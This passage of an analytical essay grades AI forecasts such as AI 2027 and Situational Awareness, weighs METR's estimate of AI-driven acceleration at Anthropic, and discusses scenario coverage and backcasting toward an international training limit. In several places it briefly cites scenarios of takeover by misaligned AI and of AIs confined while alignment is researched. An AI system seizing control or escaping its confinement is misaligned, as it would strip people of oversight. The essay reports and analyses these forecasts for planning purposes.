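| Throughout | AI-written propaganda becomes a growing force | Wrong so far |

Kokotajlo's most impressive correct prediction was that developers would get more out of a model by chaining calls so that it did more work on each problem. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which is now called inference scaling. He expected the assistants of 2026 to grow out of training on games, but the most successful ones grew out of training on code.

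Kokotajlo correctly predicted export controls but dated them well over a year too late. In both of his clear dating errors, the event came earlier than he wrote. His main substantive error was about propaganda, and he has acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. When a writer counted this error against AI 2027, Kokotajlo replied on Second Thoughts that the prediction belonged to the older story.

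The best-known assessment of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is Scott Alexander's. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years up to 2025. That seems fair, but he was introducing AI 2027, which he had helped to write. There is also a selection effect, as OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay and people still read it because it did well. Nobody has collected the AI narratives of 2021 that went wrong, so readers can't tell how much of the essay's success was luck.

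### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that the United States would start a government project to build it, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Two years later, a public scorecard covered eight of his predictions. It listed three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left the other two, which concern the late 2020s and 2030s, to be graded later.

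His clearest success was on data centre spending, which had exceeded his projections. He had also expected computing power and better algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, for a combined tenfold annual increase. Nathan Delisle audited this prediction in June 2025 and found it roughly right, though individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. That is six months of predicted growth, so the audit could not have detected a delay shorter than that. The evidence for his third success, predicting models that outdo college graduates at knowledge work, comes mostly from a benchmark on which one model scored about 83%.

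Aschenbrenner's clear miss was predicting that open-source models would fade and that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best closed systems and far cheaper. One reader objected that the very best models were still proprietary, as Aschenbrenner had said. The scorecard's creator conceded that the margin was not huge but kept the verdict, because the essays' advice to lock down the laboratories depends on secrecy keeping capable AI out of rivals' hands for a long time. Secrecy only delays rivals if they can download something nearly as good within months. The creator's condition for reopening the verdict was that the gap widen past about eighteen months for two generations of models in a row.

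The three hits are mostly extensions of existing trends, while the one miss is an assumption behind his geopolitical argument, so a score of 75% would be misleading. The scorecard also has limits, since its creator maintains a website for it and did much of the research and drafting with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### AI 2027 after its first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February 2026 that progress on numerical measures was roughly 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In July, they raised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

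| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome by the grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon in coding | A curve from the April 2025 model | Depends on which curve | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
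| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising through 2025 | Lower than the team had thought | 0.17 |
| Compute | Continued growth | Mostly as depicted | On pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The forecast had the best SWE-bench score rising 13 points from 72% by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% by making several attempts in parallel. Graders who accept that method would call the prediction slightly late, while others would call it a clear miss. The survey's respondents also overestimated scores on this benchmark. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

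There are two results for time horizons because the team made a mistake in a graph. The curve they published beside AI 2027 rose faster than the one their model produced. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model at the story's speed. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for what the team told them, while 1.04 is a better measure of the team's reasoning.

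Revenue then pulled further ahead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total. By spring, Lifland also thought valuations were about on trend.

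The low score for research speed-up is easy to misread because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025, but graded progress against the old starting point. Suppose forecasters believe AI is adding 10% to the speed of research and expect 20% by the end of the year. They later decide that it was adding 2% at the start and 12% at the end. The gain was ten points, as forecast, but measured from the old starting point it is two points out of ten, for a multiplier of 0.2. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the real case was similar, with the speed-up growing at close to the forecast rate but lower throughout. Lifland described the same figure there as a pace 17% slower than predicted, which doesn't fit that explanation. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the score compares one of the team's guesses with another.

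If the pace stays constant, dividing the story's timeline by the multiplier also gives new dates. AI 2027 puts the takeoff between the start and the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to December 2028. The team did not expect a constant pace, because it thought compute and staff would grow more slowly, and its adjusted range in February was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

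### The team's dates move back, then forward

The members of the AI Futures Project also changed their personal forecasts several times. The table gives their medians, but the rows use different milestones. In the team's model, a superhuman AI researcher comes after full automation of coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
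| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025, mainly because of the repairs to the timelines model. By August 2026 they were moving earlier, since both men's dates for the harder milestone were no later than their February dates for the easier one. The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was a METR report published five days earlier.

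### What METR found at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

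The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's estimate that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure of 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make its later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

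METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain as high as twelvefold. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

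Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements over the findings. In July, one member, Kwa (2026), had used the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic to argue that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, and noted that colleagues disagreed.

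### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number, because AI's 80% share of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72, which makes the speed-up 1.72-fold. AI 2027 reaches this level about five months after November 2026, so progress is ahead of the scenario on this measure. This result depends on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.24-fold, and if it were 3-fold, the speed-up due to AI would be 2.6-fold.

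Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast had given under 4% to a speed-up this large by November. A surprise of that size can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if AI had really caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, and 10% of the time if it had not. Starting from 4%, the probability becomes

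(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

Someone who fully trusted the old model would therefore still have doubted the speed-up. The team instead decided that the model had been wrong, but could not yet say with any confidence why. That decision is defensible because there were already good reasons to distrust the model, but it makes the new dates depend heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret.

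The team tried several other calculations, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date comes from using only the runs of its model that match METR's estimate. Other calculations extrapolate from Anthropic's staff surveys or the company's figures on how much of its research is done by AI. Nearly all the inputs come from one company, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from several. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the team moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that forecasters who found the report shocking should have changed their minds months earlier.

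### Naam's evidence from inside two other companies

The writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data about ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have both published their AI systems' success rates on internal company tasks of different lengths. Naam finds 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and AI 2027's curve overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

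Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who already knows the code might need only a tenth of that. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay the events in AI 2027 but not prevent them, since it amounts to only about five doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every four months.

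Naam's claim about growth is more damaging. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. If he is right, the gap is widening and no fixed delay can correct for it. But staff choose which tasks to give the AI, and if they hand over messier work as the models improve, success rates can stay flat. Five months is also a short period to judge a trend.

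He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They and METR could both be right, because METR ruled out only the scaling of training compute as an explanation. Anthropic could have hired more researchers or given them more chips for experiments.

### Behind and ahead at once

METR and Naam could both be right, because real task lengths could be far behind those in AI 2027 while research is ahead of the scenario. In AI 2027, AI speeds up research because agents complete longer and longer projects alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff told METR the speed-up so far comes mainly from AI that assists people. Suppose that tasks of under fifteen minutes used to fill 45% of a researcher's day and that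 AI now does them almost instantly. She would get through 1 / 0.55, or 1.8 times, as much work, even though AI did no task that would have taken her fifteen minutes or more. The company's overall progress would rise by less, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

The measures also cover different companies. METR studied Anthropic, Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, and AI 2027 describes one company, OpenBrain, that leads in everything.

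The average pace since April 2025 also differs from the current pace. At 65% of the story's speed, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the story. At 75%, the fifteen months to July 2026 covered 11.3 months. The six months in between therefore covered 5.4 months of the story, or about 90% of its speed. This estimate is rough, because the July figure was preliminary and may not combine the same measures, but it suggests that progress was close to the story's pace well before METR's report.

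The multiplier for research speed-up has changed most. In February, the team gave it the lowest score of any measure. By November, nineteen months after publication, research speed-up had reached the level that the story depicts after twenty-four months, for a multiplier of 24 / 19, or about 1.26. AI may have begun to help much more during those nine months, but some of the jump may only reflect better information, because the February score used the team's own guess and the November one used METR's estimate from inside Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not published success rates by task length, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether its AI systems also do better on long tasks.

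## Coverage and selection in the futures that get written

The AI Futures Project could grade AI 2027 because the story contained dated predictions. A scenario set contains no such predictions, but it can still fail by leaving out what actually happens. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant futures a set represents. Planners can check part of a set's coverage before they publish, but they can check the rest only years later.

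### Three tests of a set

Planners can begin by listing the critical uncertainties and checking that each one varies across the scenarios. The imaginary regulator's grid varies the pace of progress and the concentration of control, but none of its four stories covers whether AI systems do what their operators intend.

A set of scenarios can include every outcome of each uncertainty and still miss some combinations. The British set of 2026 has scenarios with very capable AI and scenarios with low adoption, but none with both. Checking every pair of outcomes would expose this gap. Suppose four things may or may not happen by 2031: fast progress, concentrated control, obedient systems and wide adoption. They make sixteen combinations, but five scenarios are enough to cover every pair of outcomes. None of the four happens in the first scenario, and all but one happen in each of the others, with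 a different one missing each time. Fast progress with low adoption appears in the scenario where only wide adoption is missing. Six scenarios can cover every pair for up to ten such uncertainties, though planners may have to drop some pairs as inconsistent.

A set of scenarios should also include one that its sponsor would rather not read about and one in which nothing dramatic happens. For a chip maker, the unwelcome scenario might be that customers stop buying, and for a charity founded to prevent an AI catastrophe, it might be that the danger turns out to be small. The uneventful scenario shows the downsides of a plan made for dramatic change.

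The hardest test of a set of scenarios is whether it included the actual outcome. Abdelwahed and colleagues applied this test to their scenario-writing program, starting from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 possible combinations. With at most five events per story, the program produced eight outcomes, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, all between pairs among those five. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time (66 / 3,003).

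But random picking is a weak baseline, since anyone who read the news in 2021 could have done better. The work also dates from 2026, so the researchers knew about the wars when they ran the test. Their scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from December 2023, but not the production stoppages of January 2024.

Vague scenarios pass this test too easily. A scenario called "Tensions Rise" would cover all three wars and most other events. Planners can prevent this by writing down what each scenario rules out.

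### What Global Trends left out

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, began its Global Trends series in the 1990s and published a new edition roughly every four years, shortly after a presidential election. World Politics Review's *How to Read the National Intelligence Council's Latest Global Trends Report* describes the 2017 edition as a baseline for the incoming administration, without explicit recommendations. The series is a good test of coverage because the council had ample access to experts and no product to sell.

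| Edition | Scenarios | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, to 2030 | Stalled Engines; Fusion; Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle; Nonstate World | Whether great powers cooperate, how unequal the world becomes, and whether states or other bodies take the lead |
| 2017, about 20 years ahead | Islands; Orbits; Communities | Whether the main response to upheaval is national, regional or local |
| 2021, to 2040 | Renaissance of Democracies; A World Adrift; Competitive Coexistence; Separate Silos; Tragedy and Mobilization | How severe global problems are, how states and others engage with the world, and what states put first |

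AI has no role in any of the four scenarios in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012), nor is it among the report's eight "black swans", disruptive surprises that include solar storms and a democratic China. The report does discuss technology at length. The Council expected robots to replace people entirely in some factories, and hoped AI would help organisations that were collecting more data than they could use. It considered the speed of that development highly uncertain, but saw little at stake in it beyond information overload.

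The economic range was narrow too. The world economy was worth $67.3 trillion in 2010. By 2030 it reaches $105.7 trillion in Stalled Engines, the "most plausible worst case", and $133.1 trillion in Fusion, the best case. Those totals imply average growth of about 2.3% and 3.5% a year. An AI boom that raised growth to 6% would fall outside that range, and so would two decades of stagnation.

By the time of *Global Trends Paradox of Progress* (2017), the council was describing AI as a threat to jobs that might also close the usual route by which poor countries develop. In a passage from the Orbits scenario that appears in HuffPost's *If Today's Geopolitical Trends Continue*, military AI systems mistake signals meant to deter for signs of aggression, and a nuclear strike follows. The report's three scenarios differ in who responds to upheaval, but all start from the same turbulent years, so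 none describes an uneventful future. None describes a very good one either, and the council conceded that the future would be "more benign than our three scenarios suggest" if the world seized its opportunities.

The 2021 edition covers AI in more detail. The council's *Structural Forces* predicts that AI will transform almost all industries by 2040, and discusses privacy, data, ethics and war. Artificial general intelligence appears only in one clause of a definition. Yet the three questions that shaped the scenarios, listed in the council's *Scenarios for 2040*, do not mention technology. Of the two most radical scenarios, one begins with the breakdown of globalisation and the other with environmental disaster.

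The 2012 and 2021 editions made different mistakes. In 2012 the council treated AI as uncertain but not very important, which was a common view then. In 2021 it treated AI as very important but left AI progress in the background, as planners do with a predetermined force. The council knew that timelines were uncertain and that general intelligence was possible, so it had reason to make the pace of AI progress a critical uncertainty. A reader of the 2021 scenarios could have prepared for five kinds of world politics without asking what would change if machines took over research.

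A set of scenarios can include an event without describing it usefully. In 2012 the council put a pandemic in Stalled Engines, alongside an American retreat from the world and the failure of the shale gas boom. Its 2017 Islands scenario placed one in 2023. By the time Covid-19 came, the shale boom had already happened, so a reader who thought Stalled Engines unlikely as a whole might have dismissed the pandemic with it. The council admits in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that earlier editions lacked a full picture of how disruptive a pandemic could be.

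### The critics and the council's defence

The council commissioned an academic review of its first four editions before it wrote the fifth. The reviewers found that the council had usually been right about the direction of change, such as China's rise, but tended to underestimate its speed. They also thought the word "trends" suggested too much continuity, and asked for more attention to crises. An institution that underestimates the speed of change will tend to leave fast futures out of its scenario sets, and the council's later treatment of AI fits that pattern.

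In *Trending Upward*, a 2012 Foreign Policy article, Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock objected that the reports relied on words such as "could" and "may", so nobody could tell afterwards whether they had been right. They wanted numerical forecasts that someone could score. A commentary in Time criticized the logic of the 2012 scenarios, arguing that Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle had both the United States and China acting against their historical habits. That objection is weaker, because a set of scenarios in which countries only behave as they have before would have poor coverage.

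The National Intelligence Council replied to such criticism by describing its purpose. In 2012 it called predicting the future "an impossible feat," and it said its 2021 scenarios were meant "to widen the aperture as to the possibilities." This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Fusion scenario never happened. It doesn't excuse the neglect of AI, because scenarios meant to widen people's view fail at that purpose if they leave out something so important.

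In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team inside the National Intelligence Council that wrote Global Trends. Her office said that the draft of the next edition broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. It did not release the draft with the accusation, so outsiders could not judge whether the problem was the analysis or its conclusions. Either way, the episode shows that a sponsor can keep an unwelcome scenario from being published, so coverage depends partly on who can stop publication.

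### Who writes AI futures

Private groups now write many of the AI scenarios that people discuss. The three narratives with the best-known track records, *What 2026 Looks Like*, *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027, all depict fast progress, and the last two also centre on a race between the United States and China. Sets of scenarios from institutions are more varied, and those from the OECD, the British government and the Centre for Future Generations each include a future in which progress slows or stalls. These are only a few prominent examples, but they suggest that the imbalance toward fast progress comes mainly from single stories. A team that writes one scenario can choose the future it finds most likely or most urgent, without having to cover slow progress as a team writing several would.

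People who expect AI to change everything soon have more reason to spend half a year describing how than people who expect useful software to spread slowly. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both came from OpenAI, where they had seen rapid progress first-hand. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting draws on a narrow range of methods and disciplines, and would like to bring in historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists. The circle is small enough that Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics of his view, in their acknowledgements.

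Funders can influence which subjects get studied even if they don't dictate conclusions. Donations pay for the AI Futures Project, and RAND's centre for AI uses donations as well as its own income. RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings, but a donor who worries about catastrophe can still direct research towards it. Other writers have a commercial interest. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm named after his essays, so he profits if investors come to share his view of where AI is heading.

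Some of the slant is deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer severe scenarios, and Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for demanding futures over comfortable ones because the resulting tools often work in milder conditions too. This is sensible for one exercise, but if every exercise does it, readers see a collection of severe futures and may mistake it for a representative sample.

The focus on two countries is partly realistic, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems. It is also an old habit of foreign-policy writing. Rivalry between the United States and China largely defines three of the council's five scenarios for 2040, none of which started from a question about AI. A story about hospitals in Nigeria or call centres in the Philippines would need different characters and experts. It might be more useful to most governments, which will buy AI systems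 rather than race to build them.

### The slower account

The best-known alternative to AI 2027 also appeared in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. A breakthrough speeds up only the first step. A hospital still has to test a new system, train staff, settle who is liable for errors and redesign its routines, and it will move carefully because mistakes can kill patients.

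| | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Where change begins | In one company, whose AIs take over its research | In many organisations, one use at a time |
| What limits the pace | Compute and the ability of AI researchers | How fast people, firms and regulators adapt |
| Time to transform society | A few years | Decades |
| Who is in control | Perhaps the AIs, depending on one committee's decision | People, who increasingly specify and supervise AI's work |
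| What would count against it | Research that speeds up little as AI takes it over | Rapid, unsupervised use of AI where mistakes are dangerous |

History partly supports the slower account. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains in American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But they add that software can reach users almost at once, as when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, and that very capable AI might help with its own deployment. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when society changes. A forecast that AGI will exist by 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast that it will have no major effect on jobs until 2045.

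That reconciles many forecasts, but not these two accounts. In AI 2027, the decisive events happen inside a company before most of the economy has adapted, so slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could turn better AI into that kind of power so quickly. The two teams narrowed the dispute in a joint article for Asterisk magazine in November 2025. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that it would stop being one if a strong form of AGI were built and put to use soon.

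Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Low AI use in British firms fits the slower account, while METR's findings at Anthropic fit AI 2027. Neither settles how much a company could do with faster research alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay, not a scenario, and it has few dated predictions that anyone could check. A faithful month-by-month version would struggle to attract readers, because its events would be things like a hospital extending its trial of a diagnostic system one month and an insurer asking for more data the next. A planner comparing the two views still needs that version, because a vivid story is more persuasive than an abstract argument even when the evidence for both is equally strong.

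### How a story spreads

Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, which had been published only weeks earlier. Its lead author was a former OpenAI employee, a popular blogger rewrote it, its title included a year, and it predicted a crisis within the current presidential term. Few of its predictions had come due by May, so people cannot have passed it on because it had proved accurate.

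In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm that sells analysis to investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is written as a memo from June 2028. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers buy less, which hurts other companies, and they cut staff too. Unemployment passes 10%, the stock market loses more than a third of its value, and people with formerly safe salaries struggle to pay their mortgages. Citrini said at the start that this was a scenario and not a prediction.

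Shares in several software, payments and delivery companies fell on the next trading day, and many reports attributed the fall to the story. Investors were also facing new uncertainty about American tariffs, so nobody can say how much of the fall the story caused. Even a fall caused by the story would not show that investors believed it. For example, an investor might think a company would lose 60% of its value in such a crisis. If the story raises her estimate of the crisis's probability from 2% to 7%, she should value the company about 3% lower, even though she still thinks the crisis is very unlikely.

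The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that businesses would adopt AI gradually and that demand for software engineers was rising. Its reply drew less attention than the story, as replies usually do. The crisis in Citrini's story is set mostly in 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to check the story against events.

Small differences in how often people share scenarios can greatly distort what readers see. Suppose writers produce 50 fast scenarios and 50 slow ones, and 10% of the fast ones and 2% of the slow ones become widely known. Readers then see five fast scenarios and one slow one. If the writers had produced 70 fast and 30 slow, more than nine in ten of the well-known ones would be fast. In either case, a reader who treated the well-known scenarios as a sample of informed opinion would be badly misled.

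A defender can reply that these stories get attention because their stakes are high, and that attention should depend on stakes as well as likelihood. If one future has a 10% chance and would do 100 units of harm, its expected harm is 10. Another with a 60% chance and 5 units of harm has an expected harm of 3. On those figures, planners should give the less likely future more than three times as much attention. The same reasoning partly justifies the focus on Washington and Beijing, whose decisions would affect everyone.

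This is a good reason to read alarming scenarios, but a scenario's popularity is a poor measure of its expected harm. Expected harm depends on how likely and how severe the events are, and famous authors and named companies help a story spread without changing either. Gradual changes can also do serious damage, for instance if employers slowly stop hiring beginners and no single month looks like a crisis.

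### Getting other futures written

The AI Futures Project's $2,500 prize for a rival to AI 2027 disappointed the team, perhaps because the sum was too small. It could not cover months of work like that behind AI 2027, and entrants had no guarantee of winning it. Funders who want an equally good scenario of slow AI progress would do better to pay a team in advance. They should choose people who think slow progress is likely, since those people will know which details make it convincing, and have the result judged by someone outside both the fast and slow camps. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

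Outside criticism can also add missing subjects. Overseas readers complained that early editions of Global Trends said too little about America's own effect on the world, and the council's reviewers agreed. In response, the council made the role of the United States one of the six main uncertainties in the 2012 edition. But consultation can still leave subjects out. For the 2017 edition, the council gathered ideas and feedback from more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, yet the pace of AI wasn't one of the questions that separated its scenarios.

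Asking more people helps little if the organisers have already decided what to hold constant across the scenarios. An easier precaution is to publish, with each set of scenarios, a list of the important assumptions they share. For the 2021 edition, that list would have included steady progress in AI, and a reader could have asked for a sixth scenario that varied this assumption.

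## Backcasting from a future someone wants

A normative scenario describes a future that somebody wants, whereas many of the best-known AI narratives describe futures that their writers fear. One way to build a normative scenario is backcasting, which starts from the desired future and works back to the steps that would produce it.

The name "backcasting" comes from John Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals and then determining how to meet them. According to *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, energy researchers had already worked this way after the oil shocks of the 1970s, by analysing the feasibility of a future that experts thought desirable. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) later proposed the method for environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

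Backcasting suits goals that present trends would miss. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) started from the British government's goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 60% below their 1990 level by 2050, and outlined several ways to get there. A cut of that size over forty years requires emissions to fall by about 2.3% every year. A planner who only extended past trends would have had little reason to examine such a path. The paper cites a 1996 article by Karl Dreborg for the view that problems like climate change require society to depart from its long-term trends.

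A forecast of British emissions in 2050 gives a likely level, whereas a backcast can start from an unlikely one. Unlike a utopia, which only describes a desired future, a backcast also tries to work out how to reach it. A plan assigns tasks to people who can carry them out, but a backcast includes steps that only foreign governments, companies or voters can take, and it may show that the future can't be reached.

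### Working back from a limit on training

Suppose the imaginary AI regulator wants an international limit on training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, to be in force by January 2031. It first has to describe that end state precisely: no developer trains a model with more than an agreed amount of compute, and foreign inspectors would detect any developer that did.

The next step is to test whether this future is possible. For now it is, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

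The regulator then works back through the preconditions. The durations in this table are made up.

| Date | What has to happen | What it requires first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | The limit takes effect | A year of trial inspections |
| January 2030 | Trial inspections begin | A year to install monitoring devices in every large data centre |
| January 2029 | Installation begins | A tested device, a list of data centres, and permission for foreign inspectors to enter |
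| January 2027 | Engineers start on the device, and chip makers start recording their customers | Money and a legal duty to keep records |

The first decision is therefore about money and record-keeping, and the regulator has to make it in late 2026. If governments started work on the device only after signing a treaty in January 2029, the limit could not take effect before January 2033.

The table lists what the goal requires, but meeting those requirements would not guarantee it. Engineers can estimate how long a monitoring device takes to build, but nobody can estimate in the same way how long the United States would take to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

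### The deal in AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a far longer account of a desired future. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in their announcement, but that description covers only the choice of policy. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide on a consulting firm's website, Hamamoto (2026) explains that the 90-page text recommends carrying out Plan A and presents the plan's effects as predictions.

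In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and companies are about a year from automating AI research. In 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China slow down together. China accepts because it too fears unemployment and rogue AI, and it is losing the race. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Most other countries then join, forming the Consortium.

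Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need to do so to be confident it is safe. Developers make almost all their research public, though customers' use of AI stays private. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Progress also has to be reversible. Better algorithms can't be recalled once they spread, so the Consortium prefers bigger data centres, which can be switched off.

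AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium then pauses. For about five years, AIs confined to secure data centres help researchers work out how to align more capable systems. In 2040 regulators loosen the rules and development continues to superintelligence. The announcement says that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, although in the scenario's own race branch it arrives in early 2031.

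Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives several reasons not to go slower. Arms control treaties tend to collapse; the nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would make cheating easier. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports the team's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The Consortium therefore has to finish its work within that time.

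The main text gives a slightly different figure, with each side confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Companies must account for their chips if they hold more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip), worth roughly $18 million. By the same figures, 1% would be 2.8 million H100-equivalents, worth about $18 billion. The deal's safety therefore comes mostly from the open projects staying far ahead of any secret one.

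The threat of "mutually assured compute destruction" backs up the inspections. China builds new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, but China would destroy them first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed.

The story depends on several decisions. The president must give up an American lead, China must open its data centres, and both countries must stop training before AI can automate research. They must stop again in 2035, when AI has just become enormously profitable. The authors don't expect all this to happen. For each of the main American strategies, the table gives Eli Lifland's estimates of the outcomes, as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of odds five authors gave that the strategy would be the one followed.

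| Strategy | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
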